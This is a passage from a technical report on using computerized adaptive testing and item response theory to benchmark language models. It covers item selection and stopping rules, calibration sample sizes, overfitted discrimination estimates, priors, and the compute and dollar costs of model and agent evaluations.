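Another approach is to ask how well an item separates the current estimate from a whole range of other abilities. The usual measure is Kullback-Leibler (KL) information. Write P̂ for the chance of a right answer at the current estimate and P for the chance at some other ability θ. Then

KL(θ) = P̂ log(P̂ / P) + (1 − P̂) log((1 − P̂) / (1 − P))

This is 0 when the two chances are equal and grows as they move apart. The selection rule adds up KL(θ) over a window around the estimate and picks the item with the largest total. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the window extends 3/√t on either side after t answers, which is 3 units after one answer and 0.6 after 25.

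Suppose the estimate is 0 and the tester can choose between a Rasch item with difficulty 0 and a sharper, harder item with a = 2 and b = 1.5. The Rasch item has more Fisher information at 0 (0.25 versus 0.18). After one answer, however, the harder item has the larger KL total, about 2.8 versus 1.9, because it would show whether the subject is much better than the estimate suggests. After 25 answers the window is narrow, and the KL rule also selects the Rasch item.

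The review *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* reports that the KL rule often reduced bias and error in tests of fewer than 30 items, or early in longer ones.

Bayesian rules instead use the whole posterior curve. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) describes two of them. One averages each item's Fisher information over the posterior, and the other picks the item that will leave the posterior with the smallest variance. A third, which *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* reviews, uses mutual information. For each item, the software computes the posterior after a right answer and after a wrong one and weights the two by their probabilities. It then picks the item expected to reduce uncertainty most. *Adapting cognitive diagnosis computerized adaptive testing item selection rules* also describes a rule that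 combines the two approaches by weighting the KL information by the posterior.

As answers accumulate, the posterior narrows around the estimate and these rules' choices become more like the Fisher rule's. The choice of rule therefore matters most for a test of 10 or 20 items, and for a test of 100 it probably matters much less than the quality of the item bank.

A tester may only want to know whether a model passes some threshold, for example on a safety benchmark. For such tests, *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) describes rules that choose the item that is most informative at the threshold, and others that use the current ability estimate. It also cites simulations in which choosing items by Kullback-Leibler (KL) information did better than both in some settings.

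### Can software learn which item to choose?

Statisticians derived the formulas for all the rules so far by hand, but researchers have also trained neural networks to choose questions, using the recorded answers of many earlier test takers. Zhuang and colleagues describe several such systems. BOBCAT holds back some of each person's recorded answers. The network picks questions from the rest, the system estimates the person's ability from the answers to those questions, and training adjusts the network so that the estimate better predicts the held-back answers. NCAT treats the same task as reinforcement learning, with a reward after each question for how well the current estimate predicts the held-back answers. GMOCAT adds rewards for covering more concepts and for not using the same questions too often.

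Zhuang and colleagues say that these systems perform better than the statistical rules but have not replaced them in practice, particularly where testers need speed or an explanation for each choice. Training is expensive, and a network can overfit its data or pick up its biases. There are also far fewer language models than students to learn from. Hofmann and colleagues had 102 models for calibration. A network seems unlikely to learn a reliable policy from so few, and the Fisher rule needs no training once the items are calibrated.

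### When should the test stop?

A fixed-length test gives every model the same number of items. The tester knows the cost in advance, but precision varies because the bank may have many good items for average models and few for the best. A precision-based test stops when the standard error falls below a target, so precision is roughly equal across models but length varies.

The target standard error should depend on the test's purpose. Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test when the standard error was smaller than the average ability gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. On HellaSwag, OLMo1-7B needed anywhere from about 20 items at the start of training to more than 80 midway through. A fixed length of 50 would have been too long at some checkpoints and too short at others.

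For a pass-or-fail decision, the test can stop once a 95 per cent interval around the estimate excludes the threshold. With matched Rasch items, that takes about 16 items if the estimate is one unit from the threshold, but about 385 if it is 0.2 units away. Testing a model close to the threshold could use every item in the bank, so the test needs a maximum length.

A minimum length is useful too, because a few lucky answers can distort the result of a short test. Li and colleagues set a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500, and tried target standard errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With a target of 0.3, tests averaged between 30 and 32 items on all five of their main benchmarks, so the minimum rather than the precision target determined the length of most of these tests.

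The precision rule can also fail when the question bank is too small. Li and colleagues ran separate tests for the subjects in MMLU, and for college chemistry they had 77 usable questions. With a target of 0.1, every model answered all 77, so the adaptive test saved no questions. With a target of 0.3, the average number of questions fell to 18, but the average gap between the ability estimated from the short test and the ability estimated from all 77 questions rose from 0.029 to 0.116.

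The stated standard error may also not always be right. If it were 0.1 and the errors followed a bell curve, the average gap between short-test and whole-bank ability estimates should be at most about 0.08. Li and colleagues found average gaps of 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.150 on GSM8K, and still about 0.14 on both when they used the same kind of estimate for the whole bank. For some models, the test may have reached its maximum length before the standard error fell to 0.1. Another likely cause is that the formula treats the item properties as exact, although they are estimates. Testers who stop at a standard error of 0.1 should therefore check some results against full-length tests before assuming that the results are that precise.

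### Using the same items too often

Choosing items by maximum information tends to select the same few highly discriminating ones repeatedly. This is a security problem for human exams because candidates can memorise questions and pass them on. Testing organisations therefore limit each item's exposure, the share of test takers who see it.

The simplest method is to choose at random among the most informative items. Antal and colleagues simulated 100 test takers and a bank of 171 items. Always picking the most informative item gave a standard deviation of 17.7 in the number of times each item appeared. Choosing at random from the ten most informative reduced it to 14.8, and a version that handled ties between equally informative items reduced it to 14.1. The improvement is modest, and the simulation was crude because every answer was a coin flip regardless of ability.

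The Sympson-Hetter method controls exposure more directly. When the rule selects an item, the software shows it with a probability set for that item, and otherwise moves on to another. This limits how often popular items appear but, as Zhuang and colleagues note, may do little to increase the use of neglected ones. The a-stratified method increases their use more, because it reserves part of each test for items with low discrimination.

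Li and colleagues choose at random from the five top-ranked items. Pairs of their tests shared between 11 and 24 per cent of their items on average, depending on the benchmark and the precision target, compared with 100 per cent for a fixed subset. Even the lowest figure, from HellaSwag, is well above the overlap of less than 1 per cent expected from choosing 41 items purely at random from the bank of 5,600, so the tests still concentrated on a small part of the bank.

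Language models' training data may contain the test questions, even though models don't pass questions on to each other. Zhuang and colleagues cite evidence that models generally do better on benchmarks published before their training data was collected than on later ones. Exposure control can't fix this for a public benchmark, because anyone can already download the whole bank. Exposure control makes more sense for a private bank, where every test sends some items to a model that another company may be running. Contamination may do more harm in an adaptive test than in a full one, because one memorised item has more influence among 30 items than among 1,000.

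Other constraints of human testing matter much less for language models. People get tired, and a long run of questions that are too hard may discourage them, but a model has neither problem. The tester can also present each item in a new conversation so that earlier items can't affect the answer. Adaptive testing assumes that ability stays constant during the test, which is safer to assume of a saved checkpoint than of a student who is learning or losing concentration. The cost of a model's answers is the main limit on the length of its test. A later section examines this cost and the computing time for selecting items.

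### Covering the whole subject

The information formula does not include an item's topic. If the most discriminating items in a mathematics benchmark all concern algebra, a short adaptive test may contain no geometry. This matters as much for models as for people, because a single ability estimate can be precise and still be a poor guide to performance on a topic the test omitted.

To balance content, the tester can set a quota for each topic and choose the most informative item from a topic that is still below its quota. Antal and colleagues also describe testlets, which are groups of items on one topic that the software always gives together. A testlet guarantees some coverage of its topic, but its items can't adapt to the answers, and they may violate local independence if they share a passage. Separate adaptive tests for each topic also guarantee coverage, but each has a smaller bank,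 like the 77 chemistry questions.

Li and colleagues argue that shortened benchmarks need explicit content balancing, although the published version of their selection loop doesn't include it. The need is clearest in safety testing. AIR-Bench 2024, one of the benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues used, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk. Six adaptively chosen prompts ranked models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (rank correlation 0.91). But if each prompt belongs to one category, six prompts leave at least 308 categories untested. A model that refuses most harmful requests but readily helps with one particular kind could get a high ability estimate without the test revealing this. A tester who wants to find such gaps needs enough items to cover every category that needs checking, even if the standard error is already small.

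## How many models and questions does it take to fit the parameters?

An adaptive test relies on estimates of each question's difficulty and discrimination, and the accuracy of those estimates depends on how many subjects were used to calibrate them. Large school examinations have thousands of students, but testers of language models often have only one or two hundred models, and the larger collections contain many that are closely related.

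### Subjects measure items, and items measure subjects

A subject's ability rests on its row of the response matrix, and an item's difficulty rests on its column. The precision of an ability therefore depends mainly on the number of items, and the precision of a difficulty mainly on the number of subjects. In the Rasch model only the gap θ − b matters, so the same formula works in both directions. If the abilities are already well estimated, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about

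SE(b) = 1 / √ΣP(1 − P)

where the sum now runs over the subjects who answered the item. If P(1 − P) averages 0.2, 100 subjects give a standard error of about 0.22 and 1,000 give about 0.07. In the other direction, a model that answers 100 such items has an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.22. Most benchmarks have several hundred items or more, so calibration usually runs short of subjects before it runs short of items.

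A large response matrix is less informative than its size suggests. If 100 models answer 10,000 items, the matrix has a million entries, but each item's difficulty is estimated from only 100 of them.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) tested how the numbers of models and items affect the estimates, using simulated answers with known parameters. The researchers varied the number of items from 200 to 5,000 with 1,000 models, then varied the number of models over the same range with 1,000 items. They ran every setting 50 times. Adding items made the ability estimates more accurate but generally did little for the difficulties and discriminations. Adding models improved the item parameters but left the accuracy of the abilities roughly unchanged. When the researchers deleted up to 80 per cent of the answers at random,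 the estimates got worse, which makes sense because with 80 per cent missing, 1,000 models supply only 200 answers per item.

Errors in the difficulty estimates do little harm to the ability estimate, because they tend to cancel. In a Rasch test of n well-matched items, they shift the ability estimate by roughly their average. If the errors are independent and each is about 0.22, their average is about 0.22/√n, while the ordinary standard error of the ability is 2/√n. Combining the two raises the total error by less than 1 per cent. 100 independent calibration models may well be enough to measure fairly typical subjects with the Rasch model.

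### Why discrimination and guessing need more data

The 2PL needs more subjects because only some of them provide much information about an item's slope. For a known difficulty, the standard error of the discrimination is

SE(a) = 1 / √Σ(θ − b)²P(1 − P)

A subject whose ability equals the item's difficulty contributes nothing to this sum, because its chance of success is one half whatever the item's discrimination. A subject whose ability is very far from the difficulty contributes little, because its answer is almost certain. For an item with discrimination a = 1, the most useful subjects are about 2.4 units above or below the difficulty, and few subjects are that far from an item of average difficulty. If abilities follow a standard normal curve, responses from 100 subjects give an estimate of such an item's discrimination with a standard error of 0.26, about a quarter of the true value.

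Hard items have larger standard errors. About 16 per cent of these subjects would pass an item with a = 1 and b = 2. If its discrimination were known, 100 subjects would give its difficulty a standard error of 0.29. If both parameters have to be estimated, the error rises to 0.57. This is because nearly all the subjects have abilities below the item's difficulty, and in that range an item with higher discrimination and somewhat lower difficulty would produce almost the same answers.

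Estimating a guessing floor requires very weak subjects. Of 1,000 subjects with standard normal abilities, only about 23 are more than two units below an item of average difficulty. Even if all 23 were guessing among four options, their success rate would have a standard error of 0.09, which is large compared with a floor of 0.25. With 100 subjects, only about two would be that far below the item. An easy item may have no subjects that far below it.

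### Items that everyone passes, or nobody does

When 98 of 100 subjects pass an item, P(1 − P) averages about 0.02 and the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 0.7. When all 100 pass, the difficulty estimate goes to minus infinity, for the same reason that the ability estimate for a perfect score goes to plus infinity. If nobody passes the item, its difficulty estimate goes to plus infinity.

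Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out a further problem with the 2PL. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. This can easily happen in a small sample. For example, an item that only the weakest model gets wrong would have infinite estimated discrimination, based on a single wrong answer.

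Testers usually remove the worst items before fitting. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items that no model had validly answered or on which every model had the same outcome, which reduced their eight safety benchmarks from 5,255 items to 5,067. Li and colleagues were stricter with easy items, discarding any that more than 95 per cent of models passed. They also discarded items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. Their limit on variation removes hard items only if no model solved them. It makes sense to keep items that a handful of models solved, because they may be needed to test the next generation of models, but their difficulty estimates will be among the least precise in the bank.

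Items that no calibration model answered correctly are a problem for the same reason. Hofmann and colleagues note that these items all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than the whole calibration set will soon reach them, and the test then can't distinguish the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting regularly with newer models.

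Adding more models doesn't always fix a failed fit. Qu and colleagues had answers from 2,211 models to six leaderboard benchmarks, but mirt, a standard IRT package, failed to produce estimates for four of the benchmarks. They attribute this to items with nearly constant answers and pairs of items with nearly identical answers. Their own method worked on all six. But on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, abilities fitted from different starting values had an average correlation of only 0.92 in several comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.36. That suggests that most runs agreed almost perfectly and a few produced very different estimates.

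### How many people, and how many language models?

The recommended sample size for human tests depends on the IRT model and the stakes. Wilcox and Pollock (2015), in *Validation and analysis of the coupled multiple response Colorado upper-division electrostatics (CUE)*, decided against IRT for a university physics test partly because even the simplest IRT model needs more than 100 students for low-stakes use, and models that include discrimination need more. For the 2PL, *Psychometric evaluation of the 28-item coping orientation to problems experienced inventory* cites a minimum of 250 to 500 respondents and at least ten respondents per item, but notes that there is no standard requirement.

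Simulations give similar numbers. In *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, the correlation between true and estimated discriminations was 0.47 with 100 people and 0.73 with 500. With 100 people, the estimated difficulties were in roughly the right order, but it took at least 500 to get their values acceptably close. With 25 or 50 people, the fit often failed to converge. Questionnaires with graded answers, such as "never", "sometimes" and "often", have more parameters per item. For a graded-answer model that also measures several traits, *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters* found that the largest drop in error came between 500 and 1,000 respondents, and *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements* cites guidelines that recommend 1,000.

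Language model studies fall on both sides of these thresholds. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated on 102 models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues on up to 192. According to Li and colleagues, tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that cuts benchmarks to about 100 items, used 395 models to fit as many as 15 separate abilities. Their own study used between 3,467 and 4,680 models, depending on the benchmark.

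The table shows what these numbers would give in the best case, where the models are independent, their abilities follow a standard normal distribution and the fit is an ordinary 2PL with one ability per model. Every item has a discrimination of 1. The average item has a difficulty (b) of 0, and the hard item has a difficulty of 2.

| Calibration set | Models | Error in difficulty, average item | Error in discrimination, average item | Error in difficulty, hard item |
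|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 395 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Li and colleagues, HellaSwag | 3,467 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

None of these studies reaches ten subjects per item, although Li and colleagues have about seven on TruthfulQA. Their HellaSwag bank has 5,600 items, so the rule would require 56,000 models. But the rule seems a poor guide here, and the number of subjects who answer each item is a better one. Adding items doesn't reduce the number of answers to existing items, and if anything it helps by making the ability estimates more precise.

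Researchers can also fit the parameters to human responses. The medical item bank in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* has 2,815 questions, calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. Even if each student answered only a small part of the bank, that is far more data per item than most language model studies have. But these parameters reflect which questions are hard for medical students, and those may not be the ones that are hard for language models.

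### A thousand models may not be a thousand subjects

The formulas above assume that, once ability is accounted for, subjects answer independently of one another. This is doubtful for language models, because developers fine-tune the same base model in many ways, merge several models into one, or train small models on the outputs of large ones. The resulting models may share gaps in knowledge, memorised answers and formatting habits. As an extreme example, if someone entered each of 100 models ten times, the software would count 1,000 subjects and report a standard error of 0.07 for a typical difficulty, although the true figure would still be 0.22.

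Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If N subjects come in groups of m, and answers to an item within a group have a correlation of ρ beyond what ability explains, the sample is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent subjects. A thousand models in families of 20 are worth about 345 if ρ is 0.1, and only 95 if it is 0.5.

The great majority of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, are probably derived from other models. Li and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues both took their answers from this leaderboard. Li and colleagues kept thousands of models. Hofmann and colleagues ended up with 102, after excluding fine-tuned, merged, distilled and further-trained models because clusters of similar models could skew the fit. They also excluded others, such as relatives of the models they planned to test, so not every missing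 model is a derivative. On the science benchmark ARC, 321 of Li and colleagues' 3,617 models belonged to a single family, Mixtral.

Hand-picked lists have the same problem on a smaller scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 192 models, 36 of them from Alibaba's Qwen series, and listed GPT-4o mini under both its general name and the name of a dated version. When they collected answers again from 16 hosted models, the two GPT-4o mini entries gave different answers on 8.0 to 9.4 per cent of items. Each entry differed more from its own earlier answers than from the other entry, so both names apparently led to the same model. Qu and colleagues count 140 models for the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, but their list has 70 names and two prompt templates, so they seem to have counted each model twice.

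Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They calculated that 40-item tests could distinguish 99.5 per cent of the pairs among 134 models on at least one safety benchmark. This shows that the models differ in ability, but two related models can differ in ability and still get the same items unexpectedly wrong. Finding ρ would require comparing their answers after subtracting what ability predicts.

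Dropping all relatives is not obviously right either, since a fine-tuned model does add some information. A tester could keep one or two models per family, or give each family a fixed total weight. Refitting the items with each family left out in turn is also worth doing. If an item's discrimination changes a lot when one family is left out, its stated precision is too high.

Getting more independent subjects is harder than it once seemed, because the big public matrices are ageing. The leaderboard answers that Qu and colleagues used date from June to December 2024. In Li and colleagues' ARC data, 2,998 models had release dates before May 2024, only 322 had later dates, and 844 had none. Collections of downloadable models also include few of the models that companies host. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues wanted both downloadable and hosted models, so they collected their own responses, about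 a million for a calibration set of fewer than 200 models.

### Items that look sharp by luck

Calibration error matters more when the test selects items by the Fisher rule than when it selects them at random. The Fisher rule tends to select items with high estimated discrimination, and an estimate can be high because the item discriminates well or because of chance error. Both tend to be true of the top-ranked items, so their estimated discriminations are too high on average, even if the estimates across the whole bank are not.

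Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, all with a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty that suits the subject. Calibration on 100 models gives discrimination estimates that scatter around 1 with a standard error of 0.26, so the 25 highest estimates will average about 1.6. If the test uses those 25 items, the software calculates an information of about 0.65 for each instead of 0.25. It then reports a standard error of about 0.25 for the subject's ability, when the correct figure is 0.40. A test that stops at a target precision would therefore stop much too early.

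With 3,467 independent calibration models, the same 25 items would have an average estimated discrimination of about 1.1, and the reported standard error would be 0.36 instead of 0.40. The effect therefore shrinks as the calibration set grows. It gets worse when the bank is larger, because more items can have their discrimination overestimated by chance, and when the items' true discriminations are similar. In the medical bank, the discriminations have a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of only 0.08. If the testers had calibrated it on 100 students, the error in each discrimination would have been about three times the real spread, and more than 90 per cent of a top item's apparent advantage would have been noise.

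Qu and colleagues ran simulations in which between 5 and 50 per cent of the items had a true discrimination of zero, which makes those items useless for ranking models. Even with 1,000 simulated models, all the fitting methods tended to estimate a positive discrimination for these items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this kind of error by splitting their models at random into two halves and fitting the 2PL to each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first fit and looked up the same items in the second. Averaged over ten random splits, these items' discrimination in the second fit was only 28 per cent of its value in the first on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38 per cent on HarmBench.

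Information is proportional to a², so an item that keeps 28 per cent of its discrimination has about 8 per cent of its stated information at its peak. A test made entirely of such items would have a true standard error more than three times the reported one. The check is harsher than normal practice, because each half had fewer than 100 models and an adaptive test also selects on difficulty. It also measures discriminations, not the error of finished tests. Even so, choosing items from an unadjusted 2PL fit on 100 models looks unsafe.

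Choosing at random among the five most informative items, as Li and colleagues do, hardly helps, since the informativeness of all five is likely to be overestimated. It is cleaner to select items with half of the models and estimate their parameters with the other half, so that chance errors in the selection don't affect the estimates, but this leaves only half as many models for each step. The Rasch model avoids the problem by giving every item the same discrimination, but this ignores real differences between items.

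### What priors can and cannot fix

The usual remedy is a prior on the item parameters, which works like the prior on ability. The tester assumes that each question's discrimination probably lies in an ordinary range, so the estimate will be extreme only if the data strongly support it.

For example, if an item has an estimated discrimination of 1.6 with a standard error of 0.26, and the prior is bell-shaped with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined estimate is about 1.34. If the same estimate came from 1,000 subjects, with a standard error of 0.08, the combined estimate would be 1.56, because the prior has less effect when the standard error is smaller. If the prior matches the true spread of discriminations in the bank, the combined estimates are right on average, even for the items that the test selects.

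Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior for discrimination, which rules out negative values and makes very large ones unlikely, and a normal prior for the item's intercept, −ab. When they repeated the split with these priors, the top 25 items kept 68 per cent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76 per cent on HarmBench. Part of this large improvement would appear even if neither fit were closer to the truth, because the priors pull both fits towards the same typical value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that most of the fitted parameters barely changed, which is reassuring. But if items kept only 68 per cent of their discrimination, the true standard error of a test made from them would still be about one and a half times the stated one.

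A narrow prior makes all the items look alike, which loses the advantage of the 2PL, while a very wide one has almost no effect on the estimates. Hofmann and colleagues use hierarchical priors, which estimate the typical value and spread from the whole bank while fitting the items. A bank with thousands of items can provide a good deal of information about that spread even when each item has only 102 answers.

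Priors also give finite difficulty estimates to items that every model passes or fails. With a standard normal prior on difficulty, a Rasch item that all 100 calibration models fail gets a difficulty of about 3.7. All such items get the same estimate, so ranking them requires answers from stronger models.

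## Where does the computation go, and what does each response cost?

People often complain that adaptive testing needs computation for every response. After each answer, the software re-estimates the subject's ability, scores all the unused items and picks one. Before testing starts, somebody has to collect a response matrix and fit the item parameters. The costs of this work range from extremely low to extremely high, so it helps to estimate them separately for five tasks: generating an answer, grading it, filling the response matrix, fitting the parameters, and re-estimating ability and choosing an item after each answer.

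Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters does about 14 billion operations. The table applies this to a bank of 14,000 items, about the size of MMLU, with 102 calibration models and tests of 100 items. It assumes every model has 7 billion parameters and handles 300 tokens per item, including the question. In the last two rows, one evaluation of the item response formula counts as ten operations.

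| Cost | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| Generating one answer | 4 trillion |
| Grading one answer with a judge model of the same size that handles 500 tokens | 7 trillion |
| Filling the response matrix with 1.43 million answers, before grading | 6 million trillion |
| Fitting the parameters in 1,000 passes through the matrix | 14 billion |
| Choosing all the items for one 100-item test | 14 million |

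Nearly all the computation goes into producing and grading answers, which any kind of test requires, and adaptive testing adds little to it. Choosing every item for a whole test takes about a thousandth of the arithmetic that the language model needs for a single token. Re-estimating the model's ability after each answer adds less than a million operations, because it involves only the items the model has already answered. Fitting the whole item bank takes about as much arithmetic as one token.

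### What an answer costs

The price of an answer depends heavily on its length. If a provider charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written, a 200-token question with a ten-token answer costs less than a tenth of a cent. The same question costs 30 cents if the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Running the whole bank of 14,000 items costs about $10 with the short answers and $4,200 with the reasoning. For the full HELM benchmark, Zhuang and colleagues cite an older figure of more than 4,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), or over $10,000 in fees, per model.

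Agent tasks usually cost more because the model has to act many times, and each call resends the growing history of the task. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction finance tasks, five attempts at each of the 40 tasks used 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, so about 97 per cent of the tokens were input. This cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on models with downloadable weights, but the same number of tokens would cost about $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8. One attempt therefore costs from less than half a cent to about 29 cents. The range is wider in *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out what others know. One attempt cost 0.2 cents with the cheapest model and 25.6 cents with the most expensive.

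Software tasks are more expensive. *EarlyEval* lists what one pass over five agent benchmarks cost in June 2026 with OpenHands, a program that lets a language model act as an agent. Dividing by the number of tasks gives these prices per task:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $1.43 | $1.52 | $1.87 |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $1.47 | $0.92 | $1.62 |
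| Commit0 | 54 | $12.48 | $5.56 | $1.19 |
| GAIA | 165 | $7.91 | $0.74 | $1.80 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $4.39 | $2.81 | $1.24 |

Each of the three models is the cheapest on at least one benchmark, and on two benchmarks the most expensive model costs more than ten times as much as the cheapest. Models differ in how many steps they take and how much they write, so price per token is a poor guide to the price of a response.

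The most expensive tasks run for hours. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis or reproducing an experiment, with a limit of three hours per task. On average, an attempt took 262 model calls and 94 minutes, and cost $48. A full run cost between $285 and $30,581 depending on the model, or nearly $400 per task for the most expensive one.

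Larger collections of agent results give more typical costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000 in total. Each attempt averaged $1.84 and roughly 115,000 tokens. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses a later version of the same data, in which 242 runs of an agent through a whole benchmark cost about $46,000, or $190 each.

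Skipping one item might save less than a tenth of a cent or several hundred dollars, depending on the task. An adaptive test may not save enough on short multiple-choice questions to justify the work of setting it up, but skipping even a few agent tasks can.

### What grading adds

Grading a multiple-choice answer costs almost nothing because it only means comparing two letters. Grading a program means running its tests, which takes machine time but no model calls. Open-ended answers usually need a person or a judge model. At the prices assumed above, a judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 costs 0.45 cents per answer, about six times the price of the short answer above but a small fraction of that of the long reasoning answer. Judging the answers of 102 calibration models to 14,000 items would cost about $6,400.

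An adaptive test reduces this cost in proportion to the number of items it skips. But it can't choose the next item until the current answer is graded, so item-by-item testing is a bad fit for benchmarks that rely on human graders. A grader who could mark a hundred answers in one afternoon would instead have to stop other work to mark each one as it arrived.

A tester can also save money within a task. *EarlyEval* monitors an agent and stops it once success or failure looks nearly certain. It uses decision trees trained on the recorded runs of other agents, which take well under a millisecond per step. On SWE-bench Verified it stopped about 35 per cent of runs early and saved 33 per cent of input tokens and 29 per cent of output tokens. Its predictions were right 95 per cent of the time, and an agent's measured success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. A language model could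 make the same predictions, but calling one at every step would use up much of the saving. Similarly, asking a large model to choose the next item could cost as much as an answer, whereas a formula costs almost nothing.

### How long does choosing an item take?

Published running times are much longer than the arithmetic suggests. Li and colleagues report averages of 9.4 to 75.5 seconds per model for ATLAS. They call these end-to-end runtimes, but their appendix defines them as the time for the whole selection loop, including the information calculations and stopping checks. The answers came from stored leaderboard results, so the times appear to include no generation.

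The next table shows the times for the strictest precision target. The last column divides each time by the product of the number of items in the bank and the number of items asked, to give the average time the software took to evaluate one item once.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items asked | Seconds per model | Milliseconds per item considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 628 | 48 | 16.0 | 0.53 |
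| ARC | 842 | 89 | 31.0 | 0.41 |
| WinoGrande | 1,046 | 70 | 41.0 | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | 1,307 | 70 | 45.7 | 0.50 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 75.5 | 0.33 |

The HellaSwag test evaluates the information formula about 230,000 times, and each evaluation needs perhaps twenty operations. An ordinary processor core can do hundreds of thousands of operations in half a millisecond, so all the evaluations should take a few thousandths of a second. Almost all of the 75 seconds must therefore be software overhead, for example from handling the items one by one in a slow language instead of all at once. A tester could also avoid most of the work by calculating in advance which items are most informative at each of a few hundred ability levels.

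These times are negligible for agent tasks but not for short questions. A small model can answer 41 multiple-choice questions in less than 75 seconds, so choosing the questions with this software might take longer than answering them. If a GPU rented at $2 an hour sits idle while the software chooses, the wasted time costs about 4 cents.

### When choosing becomes expensive

The computation needed to select items grows in proportion to the size of the item bank, because the simplest method checks every item. With a million items, a 100-item test needs about a billion operations, fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model uses to generate one token. Zhuang and colleagues describe a method that arranges the items in a search tree, so the computation grows only with the logarithm of the bank's size, and mention retrieval methods that speed up selection by as much as 200 times. Faster selection matters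 for a website that serves thousands of students at once, each expecting the next question immediately, but it hardly matters for testing a language model that takes seconds or minutes to answer.

Measuring several abilities can take a lot of computation, depending on the rule used to select items. Fisher information becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each ability, and a common rule picks the item that most increases the determinant of the summed matrix. With 15 abilities, this takes perhaps 1,500 operations per item, or about 2 billion for a 100-item test from the 14,000-item bank, which is still a small amount of computation. The Kullback-Leibler rule needs an integral over all the abilities together. If the software uses 20 points per ability, one ability needs 20 points, two need 400 and five need 3.2 million for every item. A 100-item test with five abilities would then take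 about 45 trillion operations, as many as a 7-billion-parameter model needs for 3,200 tokens. Sampling the points at random would take less computation but be somewhat less accurate.

Refitting the whole IRT model after each answer is also slow. The usual test keeps the item parameters fixed, but a fully Bayesian one would treat them as uncertain and update them along with the ability. If each refit makes 60,000 passes through a matrix of 1.43 million answers, which is plausible for a sampling method, it takes about 14 minutes on a processor core that does a billion operations per second, and 100 refits take a full day. The arithmetic is equivalent to only about 6,000 tokens of language model compute, but testing has to pause during each refit. One extra subject barely changes the item parameters, so it makes more sense to refit them between tests.

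Neural networks that choose items need a lot of computation mainly during training. Once trained, a network with a million parameters needs only a few million operations to choose an item, so it could make several thousand choices with the computation a language model uses to process one token.

### The cost of waiting

The more serious objection is that a fully adaptive test can take longer than a fixed one. Each choice of item depends on the previous answer, so the items can't run in parallel. A fixed test can run all its items at once if the tester has enough machines. Kapoor and Stroebl ran agents on hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cut evaluation from weeks to hours.

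For long tasks, adaptive testing could take more time than running the full benchmark, because it runs tasks one after another. With enough machines, all 77 tasks of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* would finish within about three hours. An adaptive test of 30 tasks, at the average of 94 minutes each, would take about 47 hours. It would save more than half the fees but take about fifteen times as long. The delay also depends on the model, since the average time per step ranged from 23 to 141 seconds. In *EnactToM*, where a task takes 16 minutes on average, 30 tasks in sequence would take eight hours.

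Giving items one at a time also wastes GPU capacity when the questions are short. To write each token, a GPU loads the model's parameters from memory, and one load can serve a whole batch of answers. Suppose a batch of 100 answers takes about as long as a single answer. A fixed test of 1,000 items then takes ten rounds, while an adaptive test of 50 items takes 50, so the adaptive test occupies the GPU five times as long despite using a twentieth as many items. In practice a large batch takes somewhat longer than a single answer, which narrows the gap. A customer who pays per token isn't charged directly for the extra GPU time, but may lose a discount for submitting requests in bulk.

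Some testers can avoid the problem by testing many models at once. For example, they can run a separate adaptive test on each of fifty checkpoints, each on its own machine, so that no machine has to wait for another. This works for a laboratory that evaluates the checkpoints after a training run, but not for someone who needs a result on a single new model the same day.

### Testing in batches or stages

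As a compromise, the tester can pick several items at a time, such as ten, run them in parallel, and update the estimate before picking the next ten. With a three-hour limit per task, a test of 30 long tasks then takes three rounds and at most nine hours, instead of 47.

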